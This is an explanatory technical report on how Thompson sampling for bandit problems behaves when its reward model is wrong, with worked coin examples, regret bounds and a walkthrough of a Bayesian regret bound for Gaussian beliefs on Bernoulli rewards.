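# Thompson sampling with a wrong reward model

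## Thompson sampling and the ways its reward model can be wrong

Thompson sampling is a method for repeatedly choosing among actions with unknown payoffs. It keeps a probability distribution over how good each action might be, draws one random guess per action from that distribution, and takes the action with the highest guess. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials that compare two treatments. Technology companies rediscovered it in the 2000s and now use it to allocate web traffic, as *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) recounts. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix among the method's users.

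Thompson sampling uses a statistical model of how rewards arise to turn data into a distribution over payoffs. This report calls that the "reward model", which here does not mean a neural network trained on human preferences. Someone has to specify the model before the data come in, and it is usually wrong somewhere. Often the error has little effect on performance, but it can also slow learning or cause the algorithm to keep playing a worse action permanently.

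### Two coins

A learner has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time and coin B 50%, but the learner does not know these rates. In each round it flips one coin, earns 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and does not see how the other coin would have landed.

This is a small multi-armed bandit problem. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, trace the name to an imagined slot machine with several arms. Each coin is an arm, meaning an action with its own unknown reward distribution. The rewards here are always 0 or 1, so they follow a Bernoulli distribution, and each arm's mean reward is its success rate.

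The usual score is regret, the expected reward lost over all rounds by not always playing the arm with the highest mean. Write Δᵢ for the gap between the best mean and the mean of arm i, and Nᵢ(T) for the number of times the learner plays arm i in T rounds. Then

R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)].

For the coins, regret is 0.1 times the expected number of flips of B. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that alternates between the coins has a regret of 50, and one that always flips B has a regret of 100. Bad luck on coin A does not add to regret, because regret is calculated from the coins' mean rewards.

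Bayesian regret also averages over the problems the learner might face. Suppose a mint makes coins whose heads rates follow some distribution, and the learner gets a new pair each time it starts. Its Bayesian regret is its regret averaged over the pairs the mint produces. A learner can have low Bayesian regret and still have high regret on an unusual pair.

### The algorithm, with two kinds of belief

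The learner assumes a prior and a likelihood. The prior is its distribution over the arms' mean rewards before it sees any data. The likelihood is the distribution it assumes an arm's rewards follow, given that arm's parameters. Bayes' rule combines both with the observed rewards to give a posterior, the updated distribution over the means. Each round then runs as follows.

1. For every arm, draw one value from the current posterior over that arm's mean.
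2. Play the arm with the largest draw.
3. Observe the reward.
4. Update the posterior by Bayes' rule and start again.

The draw in step 1 is a plausible value for the arm's success rate, and Russo and colleagues caution against confusing it with a simulated flip. The algorithm therefore plays each arm with exactly the probability that the arm is best, given the model and the data so far. In their example, two arms have had about a thousand trials each, with success rates near 0.6 and 0.4, and a third has had only a handful. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It ignores the arm that is almost certainly inferior and keeps testing the one with little data. A greedy learner, which always plays the arm with the highest estimated mean, would never go back to the third arm.

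The natural prior for coins is a Beta distribution, one of a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) analyses a version that starts every arm at Beta(1, 1), which is flat. After h heads and t tails the posterior is Beta(h + 1, t + 1), so each update just adds 1 to a counter.

Suppose coin A has landed heads 3 times and tails 2 times, and coin B has landed heads 3 times and tails once. A's posterior is Beta(4, 3), with mean 0.57, and B's is Beta(4, 2), with mean 0.67. The learner draws, say, 0.52 for A and 0.71 for B, so it flips B. The coin lands tails. B's posterior becomes Beta(4, 3), the same as A's, so the learner is equally likely to flip either coin in the next round.

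Gaussian Thompson sampling runs the same loop with a normal prior on each mean and a normal likelihood, whatever the real rewards are. Let the prior have mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and let σ² be the assumed variance, the noise variance written into the likelihood. After n plays of an arm with total reward S, the posterior is normal with

variance v = 1 / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

mean m = v · (μ₀/σ₀² + S/σ²).

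The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean, with the prior weighted as if it were σ²/σ₀² plays. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) points out that, with unit noise variance, the prior outweighs the data until the arm has been played more than 1/σ₀² times.

A common choice is μ₀ = 0 with both variances equal to 1, which reduces the formulas to m = S/(n + 1) and v = 1/(n + 1). On the same nine flips, coin A gets a mean of 3/6 = 0.5 and a variance of 1/6, and coin B gets a mean of 3/5 = 0.6 and a variance of 1/5. If the learner flips B and sees tails, B's mean falls to 0.5 and its variance to 1/6, again matching A's.

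Both learners rank the coins in the same order, but the Gaussian learner is much less certain. Before that last flip, its belief about B has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.18 for the Beta learner. The Beta learner picks B with probability 0.65, and the Gaussian learner with probability 0.57. The Gaussian learner's variance for an arm depends only on how often it has played that arm, not on the rewards it received.

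### Why use Gaussian beliefs for coins at all?

There is little reason to use Gaussian beliefs for two unrelated coins, because the Beta update takes just as little computation and fits the data exactly. Gaussian beliefs become useful when there are many arms and a result on one gives information about the others.

*Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (Liu, Devraj and colleagues, 2022) gives a computational reason for using Gaussian beliefs. Computing a posterior can be difficult in general, but it is manageable when the prior and likelihood are Gaussian. A joint normal distribution over all the means stays normal after every observation, and a few matrix operations give the new one. Suppose the learner thinks two coins probably came from the same batch, and gives their means a prior correlation of 0.5, with prior means of 0 and prior and noise variances of 1. One head on coin A raises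 A's mean from 0 to 0.5. It also raises B's from 0 to 0.25, although the learner has never flipped B, whereas separate Beta beliefs would leave B's mean unchanged.

Practical systems often get this sharing from a regression. The algorithm in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) predicts reward from features of the participant's current state, so each observation informs predictions in many other states. It uses normal priors on the coefficients and assumes normal noise.

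Some theorists use the Gaussian assumption only to design the algorithm. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2012) defines its algorithm with Gaussian priors and likelihoods, then proves a guarantee that holds even if the rewards are not Gaussian, provided their tails are light enough. *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private* (2024) likewise runs the unit-variance Gaussian version on bounded rewards and stresses that the algorithm's priors need not match the real distributions. So a wrong model does not by itself make the method fail, and much depends on which part of the model is wrong.

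### Three separate errors

A wrong prior gives the learner mistaken beliefs about the arms before it sees any data. Suppose a learner starts coin A at Beta(30, 70), as if it had already seen about 30 heads in 100 flips. If coin A actually lands heads 60% of the time, it would take about 200 real flips to raise the learner's estimate to 0.5. The data can correct this mistake only if the learner keeps flipping a coin that looks bad to it. For one fixed pair of coins, a prior is more wrong the less weight it puts near the actual rates. "Wrong prior" has a more precise meaning under Bayesian regret, where the true prior is the distribution of coins that the mint produces.

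The noise model can be wrong even when the prior is fine. A Gaussian likelihood treats rewards as continuous, but a coin's reward is either 0 or 1. The assumed variance may also be wrong. Coins A and B have variances of 0.24 and 0.25, so σ² = 1 overstates the variance about fourfold. *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of Bayesian methods in deep reinforcement learning, notes that the noise scale is usually a fixed setting that someone must guess or tune in advance.

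Errors of this kind can make the learner's uncertainty about the mean wrong without distorting its estimate of the mean. Hoff and Wakefield (2012), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, simulated a regression in which the real noise grew with the predictor while the model assumed it was constant. The slope estimate was consistent, but with 500 observations the model's 95% intervals contained the true slope only 68% of the time. Statisticians who only want the estimate can tolerate a bad interval, but it is a problem for Thompson sampling because the width of the posterior determines how much it explores. Liu and colleagues' computational argument for Gaussian beliefs does not establish what σ² should be.

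A reward model can also be wrong about how the noise in different observations is correlated. In one experiment by Russo and colleagues, a commuter chooses among 184,756 routes, and shared conditions such as the weather slow many roads at once. A learner that treated each road's delay as independent did substantially worse than one that modelled the shared delays, even though both had the right distribution for each individual road.

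The remaining error is a model class that cannot reproduce the arms' true means. Suppose a drug has three doses with success rates of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, and the reward model makes the success rate a linear function of dose. No straight line passes through those three points, so more data will not help. A prior that gives zero probability to the true means has the same effect, so it counts as this kind of error rather than as an ordinary bad prior.

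The Gaussian learner on coins makes the first two mistakes. Its noise distribution is wrong, and its prior puts weight on impossible success rates below 0 and above 1. But its model class is wide enough to include the true means, 0.6 and 0.5, because a normal distribution can have any mean.

### Where a wrong model ends up

When no model in the class is true, the posterior still has to go somewhere as data accumulate. Where it goes depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution fits data from another. For a true distribution P and a model Q over discrete outcomes,

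KL(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

This is the average, over data that really come from P, of the log of how much more probable P makes each outcome than Q does. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and swapping P and Q generally changes the answer. For two coins with heads rates p and q it becomes

kl(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For two normal distributions with the same variance σ² it is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ².

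The best-fitting wrong model is the one in the learner's class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Statisticians call its parameter pseudo-true. An example shows why the posterior moves towards it. Suppose the learner knows the correct rate for coin B, 0.5, but considers only 0.4 and 0.9 for coin A, whose true rate is 0.6. The divergences from the true rate are kl(0.6, 0.4) = 0.08 and kl(0.6, 0.9) = 0.31, so 0.4 fits better. Each flip of A shifts the log odds towards 0.4 by the difference, 0.23 on average. After 20 flips with 12 heads, the data favour 0.4 by about 100 to 1, and the learner becomes nearly certain that A is the worse coin.

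In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a limiting set of parameter values, which depends on the model, the prior's range and the actual distribution of the data. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it may contain several values when the model is wrong, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on one of them. The set usually consists of the KL minimisers. For a Gaussian likelihood with fixed variance, the only minimiser is the true mean, so a Gaussian learner can still find the better coin.

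Bandits add a complication because the learner's choices determine which data it sees. Berk's argument applies directly when the mix of actions stays fixed. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) explains that the argument extends to a mix that settles down over time, but that it does not establish whether the mix will settle. In the three-dose example, data from the low and middle doses fit a rising line, which makes the high dose look best, while data from the middle and high doses fit a falling line, which makes the low dose look best. The best-fitting model therefore depends on which doses the learner has been choosing. When each arm has its own parameter, as the coins do, the fits are separate and this problem does not arise.

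### How fast regret grows

Even a learner with a perfect model has to pay something to find out which coin is better. Lai and Robbins worked out the least it can pay in the long run. Their theorem covers any rule whose regret, on every problem in the class, eventually grows more slowly than every positive power of T. The condition is there to exclude rules such as "always flip A", which has zero regret when A happens to be the better coin and is hopeless otherwise. For Bernoulli arms with best mean μ*, every rule that meets the condition satisfies

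lim inf R(T) / ln T ≥ Σ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and T goes to infinity.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives the proof for two arms, which compares the real problem with a nearby one. In both problems coin A's rate is 0.6, but coin B's rate is 0.5 in the real problem and slightly above 0.6 in the nearby one. If the learner flips B only m times, B in the nearby problem produces results typical of the real B with probability of roughly exp(−m · kl(0.5, 0.6)). Unless m is at least about ln T / kl(0.5, 0.6), this probability is so large that the learner would too often neglect B in the nearby problem, where B is best, and its regret there would break the condition.

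Since kl(0.5, 0.6) is 0.0204, a good learner must flip the worse coin about 49 · ln T times in the long run, for a regret of about 4.9 · ln T. This formula gives a regret of about 34 at a thousand rounds and 68 at a million, but the theorem holds only in the limit and doesn't bound the regret at any particular T.

Thompson sampling with the right likelihood matches this lower bound. *Thompson Sampling* (Kaufmann, Korda and Munos, 2012) proved this for Bernoulli rewards, settling a question open since 1933, and Agrawal and Goyal later gave a simpler proof. A newer benchmark is the number of mistakes, meaning plays of an inferior arm. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) shows that when the prior is also correct, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes in expectation as any other policy, and that no smaller factor is possible.

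Logarithmic bounds describe a fixed problem over a long time and are of little use when the arms are almost equal. For coins with rates of 0.501 and 0.5, the Lai–Robbins expression at 1,000 rounds is about 3,450, but a learner could lose at most 1. Square-root bounds cover this case because they hold for every pair of coins. Telling apart two coins whose rates differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² flips, and no learner can lose more than ΔT over T rounds, so the worst gap for a given T is around 1/√T, and the loss there is around √T. Agrawal and Goyal proved that Thompson sampling with Beta beliefs loses at most a constant times √(NT ln T) for N arms, which is close to the best that any algorithm can guarantee.

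The practical difference becomes clear as an experiment gets longer. The table compares a run of 1,000 rounds with one of 1,000,000.

| Regret grows like | Total regret multiplies by | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| ln T | 2 | falls to 1/500 |
| √T | about 32 | falls to about 1/32 |
| T^0.8 | about 250 | falls to about 1/4 |
| T | 1,000 | does not fall |

Polynomial regret grows like T raised to a power below 1, such as the 0.8 in the table or the 0.5 of square-root regret. On a fixed pair of coins, a learner with polynomial regret has lost the logarithmic guarantee. It is still improving, but perhaps too slowly to help in a short experiment. Linear regret means the learner has stopped improving. For example, the learner that allowed coin A only the rates 0.4 and 0.9 flips B almost every time, and its regret grows by about 0.1 per round for as long as it runs.

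## A Gaussian learner on Bernoulli rewards

The learner that allowed coin A only two possible rates never recovers from its mistake. A Gaussian learner also has a false model, but in the long run it flips coin A in almost every round. Its error does lead to extra flips of the worse coin. The extra flips are negligible for some pairs of coins, but for others the learner flips the worse coin dozens of times as many times as it needs to.

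### Why it still finds the better coin

The Gaussian learner estimates a coin's rate of heads as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of heads, and the prior's weight shrinks as flips accumulate. By the law of large numbers, the share of heads converges to the coin's true rate, so the estimate does too. For any other reward distribution with a finite mean, the estimate converges to that mean in the same way.

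With prior and noise variances of 1, the posterior's standard deviation after n flips of a coin is 1/√(n + 1), regardless of the outcomes. It is 0.1 after 99 flips and 0.01 after 9,999. So if the learner keeps flipping both coins, its beliefs narrow around 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the chance of B's draw exceeding A's tends to zero.

Unlike a greedy learner, which can abandon a coin too early, this learner never stops flipping either coin for good. Suppose it did stop flipping B after some round. B's posterior would then stay fixed, and because a normal distribution gives some probability to every interval, each draw for B would exceed 0.7 with a fixed probability c above zero. The learner would flip A in every round, so A's posterior would narrow around 0.6 and its draws would almost always fall below 0.7. The chance of flipping B would therefore stay above c/2 in every later round. An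 event with that chance in every round is certain to happen eventually, which contradicts the assumption that the learner had stopped flipping B. The argument also works with the coins swapped, and with more than two arms. *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2022) relies on a general theorem of this kind by May and colleagues, under which the learner plays the inferior arm infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of all rounds.

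How quickly the learner returns to a neglected coin depends on how wide its posteriors are. Suppose coin A's first ten flips all land tails, which happens about once in 10,000 runs. The Gaussian posterior for A then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the posterior for B is already narrow and centered near 0.5, the learner flips A with a probability of about 0.05, or once every 20 rounds. After the same flips, a Beta learner has the posterior Beta(1, 11), under which A's rate exceeds 0.5 with a probability of only 1 in 2,048. The Gaussian learner returns to A about a hundred times sooner in this example because it overestimates the noise.

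Gaussian beliefs can produce impossible heads rates, such as a draw of 1.3, but these do no lasting harm. The algorithm only compares draws with one another, so such values just cause some extra exploration.

### Likelihoods that fit the mean

Many other likelihoods also lead the learner to the true mean when they are wrong. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-Time Regret of Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Exponential Family Multi-Armed Bandits*, work with one-parameter exponential families. These are sets of distributions whose densities have the form

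p(x | θ) = exp( xθ − b(θ) + c(x) ).

Here θ is the parameter, c(x) contains the terms that do not involve θ, and b(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The Bernoulli, Poisson and exponential distributions have this form, as does the normal distribution with known variance. The first derivative b′(θ) is the distribution's mean, and the second derivative b″(θ) is its variance.

Suppose the real rewards follow some other distribution P with mean μ. The best-fitting θ is the one that maximises the average log-likelihood of data from P, which is

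μθ − b(θ) + a term that does not depend on θ.

Apart from that last term, the expression depends on P only through its mean μ. It is maximized where b′(θ) = μ, and b′(θ) is the model's mean. So if some member of the family has mean μ, the best-fitting model has exactly the true mean, however badly it matches P in other respects.

A Poisson likelihood, for example, is meant for counts. A learner that uses it for coin A settles on a Poisson distribution with mean 0.6, which implies that 12% of flips give a reward of 2 or more. No flip does, but the learner still ranks the coins correctly. A Poisson distribution with mean 0.6 also has a variance of 0.6, compared with 0.24 for the real coin, so the learner's beliefs narrow more slowly than they should and it explores more.

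The Bernoulli likelihood allows only rewards of 0 and 1, so it doesn't directly apply to values in between. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a simple fix. When an arm returns a reward r, the learner flips a simulated coin that lands heads with probability r and updates its Beta beliefs with the result. The flips have the same mean as the real rewards but add noise. For example, an arm that always returns 0.5 looks like a fair coin to the learner.

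With another likelihood, the learner may estimate something other than the mean. The following counterexample is an illustration, not a published result. A Laplace distribution has density proportional to exp(−|x − m|/s), with a sharp peak at m and heavier tails than a normal distribution. Fitting m by maximum likelihood minimises the total absolute error, so the estimate is the median.

Arm C always pays 0.3. Arm D pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so it has the higher mean, 0.4, but its median is 0. For a guess m between 0 and 1, the expected absolute error on D is

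0.6 · m + 0.4 · (1 − m) = 0.4 + 0.2m,

which is smallest at m = 0. A learner with a Laplace likelihood therefore becomes nearly certain that C is worth 0.3 and D is worth nothing. It plays C almost every time, and its regret grows by about 0.1 per round. A Gaussian learner on the same arms arrives at 0.3 and 0.4 and ends up playing D.

Unlike the straight-line model of the three drug doses, the Laplace class contains the true mean, 0.4, but the data favour a different value. With s = 0.25, 100 plays of D that pay out 40 times favour m = 0 over m = 0.4 by a factor of e³², or about 80 trillion. When choosing a convenient likelihood, it matters more that its best fit has the right mean than that its shape resembles the data.

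### A guarantee for every set of arms

The convergence argument gives no rate, so it doesn't rule out very slow learning. Agrawal and Goyal proved a regret bound for Gaussian Thompson sampling with an assumed variance of 1, for any reward distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Over T rounds with N arms, regret is at most a constant times √(NT ln N), and the same constant works for every set of arms.

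They also proved that this bound is the best possible for the algorithm, because its regret is of that order on some problems. The best guarantee for any bandit algorithm is of order √(NT), so Gaussian Thompson sampling's guarantee is worse by a factor of √(ln N).

A rough calculation explains the extra factor. Suppose the learner has played each of many inferior arms n times. Each draw has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the largest of N such draws tends to be about √(2 ln N / n) above the arms' mean. The learner will pass over the best arm in most rounds until this excess falls below the gap Δ, which takes about 2 ln N / Δ² plays of every inferior arm. If Δ is around √(N ln N / T), those plays take up all T rounds. The learner then loses Δ in most rounds, for a total of about √(NT ln N).

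#### How the proof works

The proof limits how often the learner plays one inferior arm. For the two coins, place thresholds at 0.533 and 0.567, which divide the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 into thirds. *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (2021) uses the same thirds in its version of the argument. Every flip of B then has one of these explanations:

- B's observed average is misleadingly high, above 0.533.
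- B's average is reasonable, but its draw is above 0.567.
- B's average and draw are both reasonable, but A's draw is even lower than B's.

Because the rewards are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the chance that B's average after n flips is at least Δ/3 above its true mean is at most exp(−2nΔ²/9). Summing this bound over all n shows that the expected number of flips after which B's average is that high is at most of order 1/Δ², however long the run lasts. This step uses no properties of the normal distribution.

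High draws from B become rare as its posterior narrows. After n flips of B, the chance that a draw lands at least Δ/3 above the posterior mean is at most exp(−nΔ²/18), which falls below 1/T once n exceeds 18 ln T / Δ². The logarithm in the final bound comes from these flips.

Flips of B caused by low draws from A are harder to bound. Let p be the probability that A's draw exceeds 0.567. Agrawal and Goyal show that the chance of flipping B when B's average and draw are both reasonable is at most (1 − p)/p times the chance of flipping A. Since p changes only when the learner flips A, the expected number of such flips of B between two consecutive flips of A is at most 1/p − 1, which is also the expected number of low draws from A before one exceeds 0.567.

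A run of tails on coin A could make p very small and this wait very long, but long waits are improbable enough to keep the average wait bounded. The chance that A's average after j flips is too low by d is at most exp(−2jd²), and the wait that follows is roughly exp(jd²/2) rounds. The product of the two is exp(−3jd²/2), which shrinks as j grows. Assuming a much smaller variance is dangerous because the waits would then grow faster than their probability shrinks.

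Together these steps limit the expected plays of an arm with gap Δ to a constant times ln(TΔ²)/Δ², unless the gap is tiny. Multiplying this limit by Δ bounds the expected loss from that arm. Playing an arm with a tiny gap loses at most Δ per round in expectation, so the proof treats arms with gaps above and below √(N ln N / T) separately. Adding the losses from the two groups gives a bound of order √(NT ln N).

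#### The size of the constant, and later bounds

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Adaptive Posterior Sampling Algorithms for Bandits*, point out that the logarithmic bound in Agrawal and Goyal's proof has a coefficient of 288(e⁶⁴ + 6), or about 1.8 × 10³⁰. This makes the bound too large to usefully limit the regret of any run that could take place. The e⁶⁴ comes from the wait for a good draw from the best arm. Hu and colleagues show that this wait averages at most 29 draws and becomes negligible once the learner has played the best arm about 43 ln(TΔ²)/Δ² times.

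The improved bound has a coefficient of 1,270. For the two coins, it still stays above 0.1T, the regret of always flipping B, until about 1.2 million flips. Even the improved theorem gives evidence about how regret grows but isn't useful for predicting how much regret to expect.

Agrawal and Goyal's bound for Beta beliefs contained ln T, while their bound for Gaussian beliefs contained ln N. For several years, the learner with the wrong likelihood therefore had the better worst-case guarantee, because of a limitation in the proofs. Jin and colleagues later proved a √(NT ln N) bound for Beta beliefs on Bernoulli rewards, along with the exact Lai–Robbins rate. They noted that nobody had shown a comparable long-run guarantee for Gaussian beliefs on these rewards.

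Small changes to the algorithm remove the remaining √(ln N) factor. *MOTS* (2020) does this by clipping the draws. Jin and colleagues instead make a random draw for each arm only with probability 1/N, and otherwise use the arm's sample mean. The more inferior arms there are, the more likely it is that at least one gets a lucky draw, and drawing less often offsets this. *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* shows that the learner can update in batches instead of after every flip and keep the √(NT ln N) guarantee, using on the order of N ln T batches.

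### What the wrong shape costs

These worst-case bounds are too loose to show how much the learner loses by using a normal likelihood for coins. Fan and Glynn give a much sharper result for a fixed set of arms. For Gaussian Thompson sampling with assumed variance σ², on any reward distributions with finite means, the number of plays of an inferior arm satisfies

Nᵢ(T) / ln T → 2σ² / Δᵢ²

with probability 1, provided that one arm is strictly best. The real noise does not appear in the formula.

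Each flip of the inferior arm, B, makes the next one less likely. By the time the learner has flipped B many times, it has flipped A far more often, so A's draws stay very close to 0.6 and B's draw has to make up the whole gap Δ. With σ² = 1 and 1,000 flips of B, a draw must land 3.2 standard deviations above B's mean to reach 0.6, which happens about once in 1,300 rounds. After 2,000 flips it must land 4.5 standard deviations above, which happens about once in 260,000 rounds. The wait after j flips grows roughly like exp(jΔ²/2σ²), and it reaches the length of the run, T, when j is about 2σ² ln T / Δ².

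The Lai–Robbins benchmark for the same quantity is ln T / kl(μᵢ, μ*). The table compares the two for the original coins and for a pair with rates of 2% and 1%, which could be the click rates of two advertisements. Each entry times ln T is the long-run number of plays of the worse arm.

| Success rates | Optimal | Gaussian, σ² = 1/4 | Gaussian, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 49 | 50 | 200 |
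| 0.02 and 0.01 | 321 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

The largest variance that a reward between 0 and 1 can have is 1/4, so it is a natural choice when one knows the range of the rewards but not the rates. For the original coins, 1/4 is close to the real variances, and the learner makes only about 2% more flips of B than the optimum. For the rare successes, it leads to about 16 times too many plays, and a variance of 1 leads to about 62 times too many.

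A formula that Jin and colleagues quote for exponential families explains the difference:

kl(μ, μ′) = ∫ (x − μ)/V(x) dx, taken from μ to μ′,

where V(x) is the variance of the distribution with mean x. If V were constant, the integral would be Δ²/2V, and the optimal number of plays would be 2V ln T / Δ². That is the Gaussian learner's rate with the correct variance. A coin's variance is x(1 − x), which is nearly constant between 0.5 and 0.6 but very small near zero. For rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the optimal number of plays corresponds to a constant variance of about 0.016. So for these pairs most of the cost of the "wrong shape" is really the cost of a wrong variance.

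Setting σ² to 0.016 would bring the typical number of plays down to the optimum for the second pair. But the learner would have to know the rates roughly to choose this value, and assuming too little noise can leave it stuck on the worse arm.

Since x(1 − x) in the formula never exceeds 1/4, the divergence is at least 2Δ². In the long run, a Gaussian learner with σ² = 1/4 therefore never does better than the optimum, and one with σ² = 1 plays the worse arm at least four times as often as the optimum, whatever the coins' rates. Hu and colleagues conjecture that Gaussian beliefs can never achieve the optimal long-run rate on bounded rewards. Fan and Glynn's limit already implies this for Bernoulli arms when the assumed variance is 1, because the average number of plays cannot stay below the typical number in the long run.

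Expected regret can, however, be much higher than regret in a typical run. Fan and Glynn warn that even slight misspecification can make expected regret grow like a power of T, because of rare runs in which the learner badly underestimates the best arm. The expected-regret bound in Agrawal and Goyal's proof rules this out for Bernoulli rewards when the learner assumes σ² = 1. The extra exploration from assuming unit variance increases regret in ordinary runs, but it also protects the learner against the rare bad ones.

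With σ² = 1 on the original coins, the limiting formulas give about 2,760 flips of B in a million rounds, with a standard deviation of about 530 across runs. If the actual flips were less noisy, the standard deviation would be smaller, but the typical count would stay the same.

These limits can take a long time to become accurate. With σ² = 1 and rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the formula is not a useful guide for runs shorter than about 530,000 rounds, because it predicts more plays of the worse arm than simply alternating between the arms would give. In Fan and Glynn's simulations with two normally distributed arms and a gap of 0.7, the average regret of Thompson sampling was still approaching its predicted value at 50,000 rounds, and convergence took longer with larger assumed variances.

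*MINTS* (Wang, 2026) obtains the same long-run rate with a prior only on which arm is best, not on the mean rewards. The algorithm then weights each arm by the highest Gaussian likelihood that the data can have if that arm is best. Suppose coin A has landed heads in 3 of 5 flips and coin B in 3 of 4. The likelihood is highest with means of 0.6 for A and 0.75 for B, which makes B the better coin. If A must be at least as good as B, the best fit sets both means to 0.667. With σ = 1, this lowers the likelihood by only 2.5%, so with equal prior weights the algorithm picks B with probability 0.51.

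Wang proves that if rewards have finite variance and one arm is strictly best, regret divided by ln T tends to the sum of 2/Δᵢ over the inferior arms in almost every run. This is the unit-variance Gaussian rate again, so removing the prior on the means does not change the long-run regret caused by the likelihood.

Hu and colleagues compared Beta and Gaussian versions of Thompson sampling in a simulation with 20 Bernoulli arms, one with a success rate of 0.9 and the others 0.8, over 100,000 rounds. Their new algorithms use Gaussian beliefs, and one setting is ordinary Gaussian Thompson sampling. None of them beat the Beta version. Hu and colleagues explain that Beta posteriors can be much narrower than Gaussian ones for the same data, which reduces exploration. After a large number n of plays of an arm with rate 0.8, the Beta posterior's variance is about 0.16/n, compared with 1/n for the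 Gaussian. For these arms, the long-run formulas give a regret at 100,000 rounds of about 490 for the Beta learner and 4,400 for the Gaussian one, although either formula may be inaccurate over that many rounds.

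## A Bayesian regret bound for Gaussian beliefs in a Bernoulli world

The guarantees so far hold for one fixed set of arms at a time. Bayesian regret averages over sets of Bernoulli arms drawn from a prior. Liu and colleagues bound this regret for a learner that replaces the true prior with a Gaussian one. Their bound applies to any algorithm that would learn efficiently if rewards were Gaussian, and it allows a result on one arm to change beliefs about another. They note that in earlier bounds, the extra regret from using a wrong model grew with the square of the number of rounds or exponentially with the number of arms. In their bound, it grows no faster than √T, where T is the number of rounds.

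### The real and the imagined environment

In the real environment, the vector θ of success rates, one per arm, comes from the true prior, and every play returns 0 or 1. In the imagined environment, the vector of means θ̃ comes from a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀, and each reward is the chosen arm's mean plus normal noise with variance σ². The learner plays in the real environment but updates its beliefs as if it were in the imagined one.

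This section uses one example throughout, in which two coins have rates drawn independently from Beta(2, 2), a symmetric distribution that peaks at 0.5. The learner assumes a Gaussian prior with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75 for each coin, and a noise variance of σ² = 3. If coin A lands heads on the first flip, the learner's posterior for A has mean 0.6 and variance 0.6, and its belief about B stays the same. Under those beliefs, the expected rate of the better coin is 1.02, whereas the true prior and the same flip give 0.68.

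Both figures come from the same history but use different probability laws. Liu and colleagues call this switch a change of measure. It differs from ordinary conditioning because a history of exact 0s and 1s has probability zero in the imagined environment. The Gaussian updating formulas still give a result for such a history, and the proof uses that result.

### Regret per unit of information

The bound rests on a quantity called the information ratio, which compares what a learner expects to lose in the next round with what it expects to find out:

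Γ = (expected regret in the next round)² / (information gained in the next round),

taking the largest value over all possible histories. Information here means mutual information, the average amount by which observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the nat, which uses natural logarithms. Finding out which of two equally promising coins is better takes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

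A low ratio means that the learner takes large expected losses only when it also expects to learn a lot. Under the learner's initial beliefs in the example, the better coin has an expected mean of 0.99 and the chosen coin has an expected mean of 0.5, so the expected regret is 0.49. One flip gives the learner ½ · ln(1 + 0.75/3) ≈ 0.11 nats of information about the means, so the ratio in that round is 0.49²/0.11, or about 2.1.

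Suppose the model is correct. If the learner gains Iₜ nats in round t, its expected loss in that round is at most √(Γ · Iₜ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the losses over T rounds add up to at most √(Γ · T · ΣIₜ). The learner cannot gain more than the total information I available, so if I is finite, the regret is at most √(Γ · I · T).

With normal priors, however, the total is infinite, because the means are real numbers with endless decimal places. Liu and colleagues therefore count only information about a learning target, a less detailed summary of the environment. They define the target so that θ̃ equals the target plus normal noise with covariance δ²Σ₀. For A arms, the target contains (A/2) · ln(1/δ²) nats. The ratio then excludes a small loss, up to a tolerance ε, in every round. With two arms and δ² = 1/5,000, the target contains 8.5 nats, and the tolerance in the example is 0.017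 per round.

### The bound and its two assumptions

The optimism assumption requires the learner's expected value for the best arm, averaged over real histories, to be at least as high as the true expected value in every round. An optimistic learner keeps exploring because it expects to find something better. The Gaussianity assumption requires the learning target and the imagined means to have a joint normal distribution, a condition that the blurred copy always satisfies.

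Under these two assumptions, Theorem 2 of the paper bounds the Bayesian regret of any algorithm on Bernoulli arms:

R(T) ≤ √(I · Γ · T) + εT + γ · √(2 · KL(θ, θ̃) · T).

- √(I · Γ · T) is the cost of learning. I is the information in the target, and Γ is the algorithm's information ratio in the imagined environment. Nobody has to work out how the algorithm behaves in the real one.
- εT is the cost of settling for the blurred target.
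- The remaining term is the cost of the mismatch between the two priors. KL(θ, θ̃) is the divergence of the imagined prior from the true one, and γ is the highest posterior mean that any history of 0s and 1s could produce.

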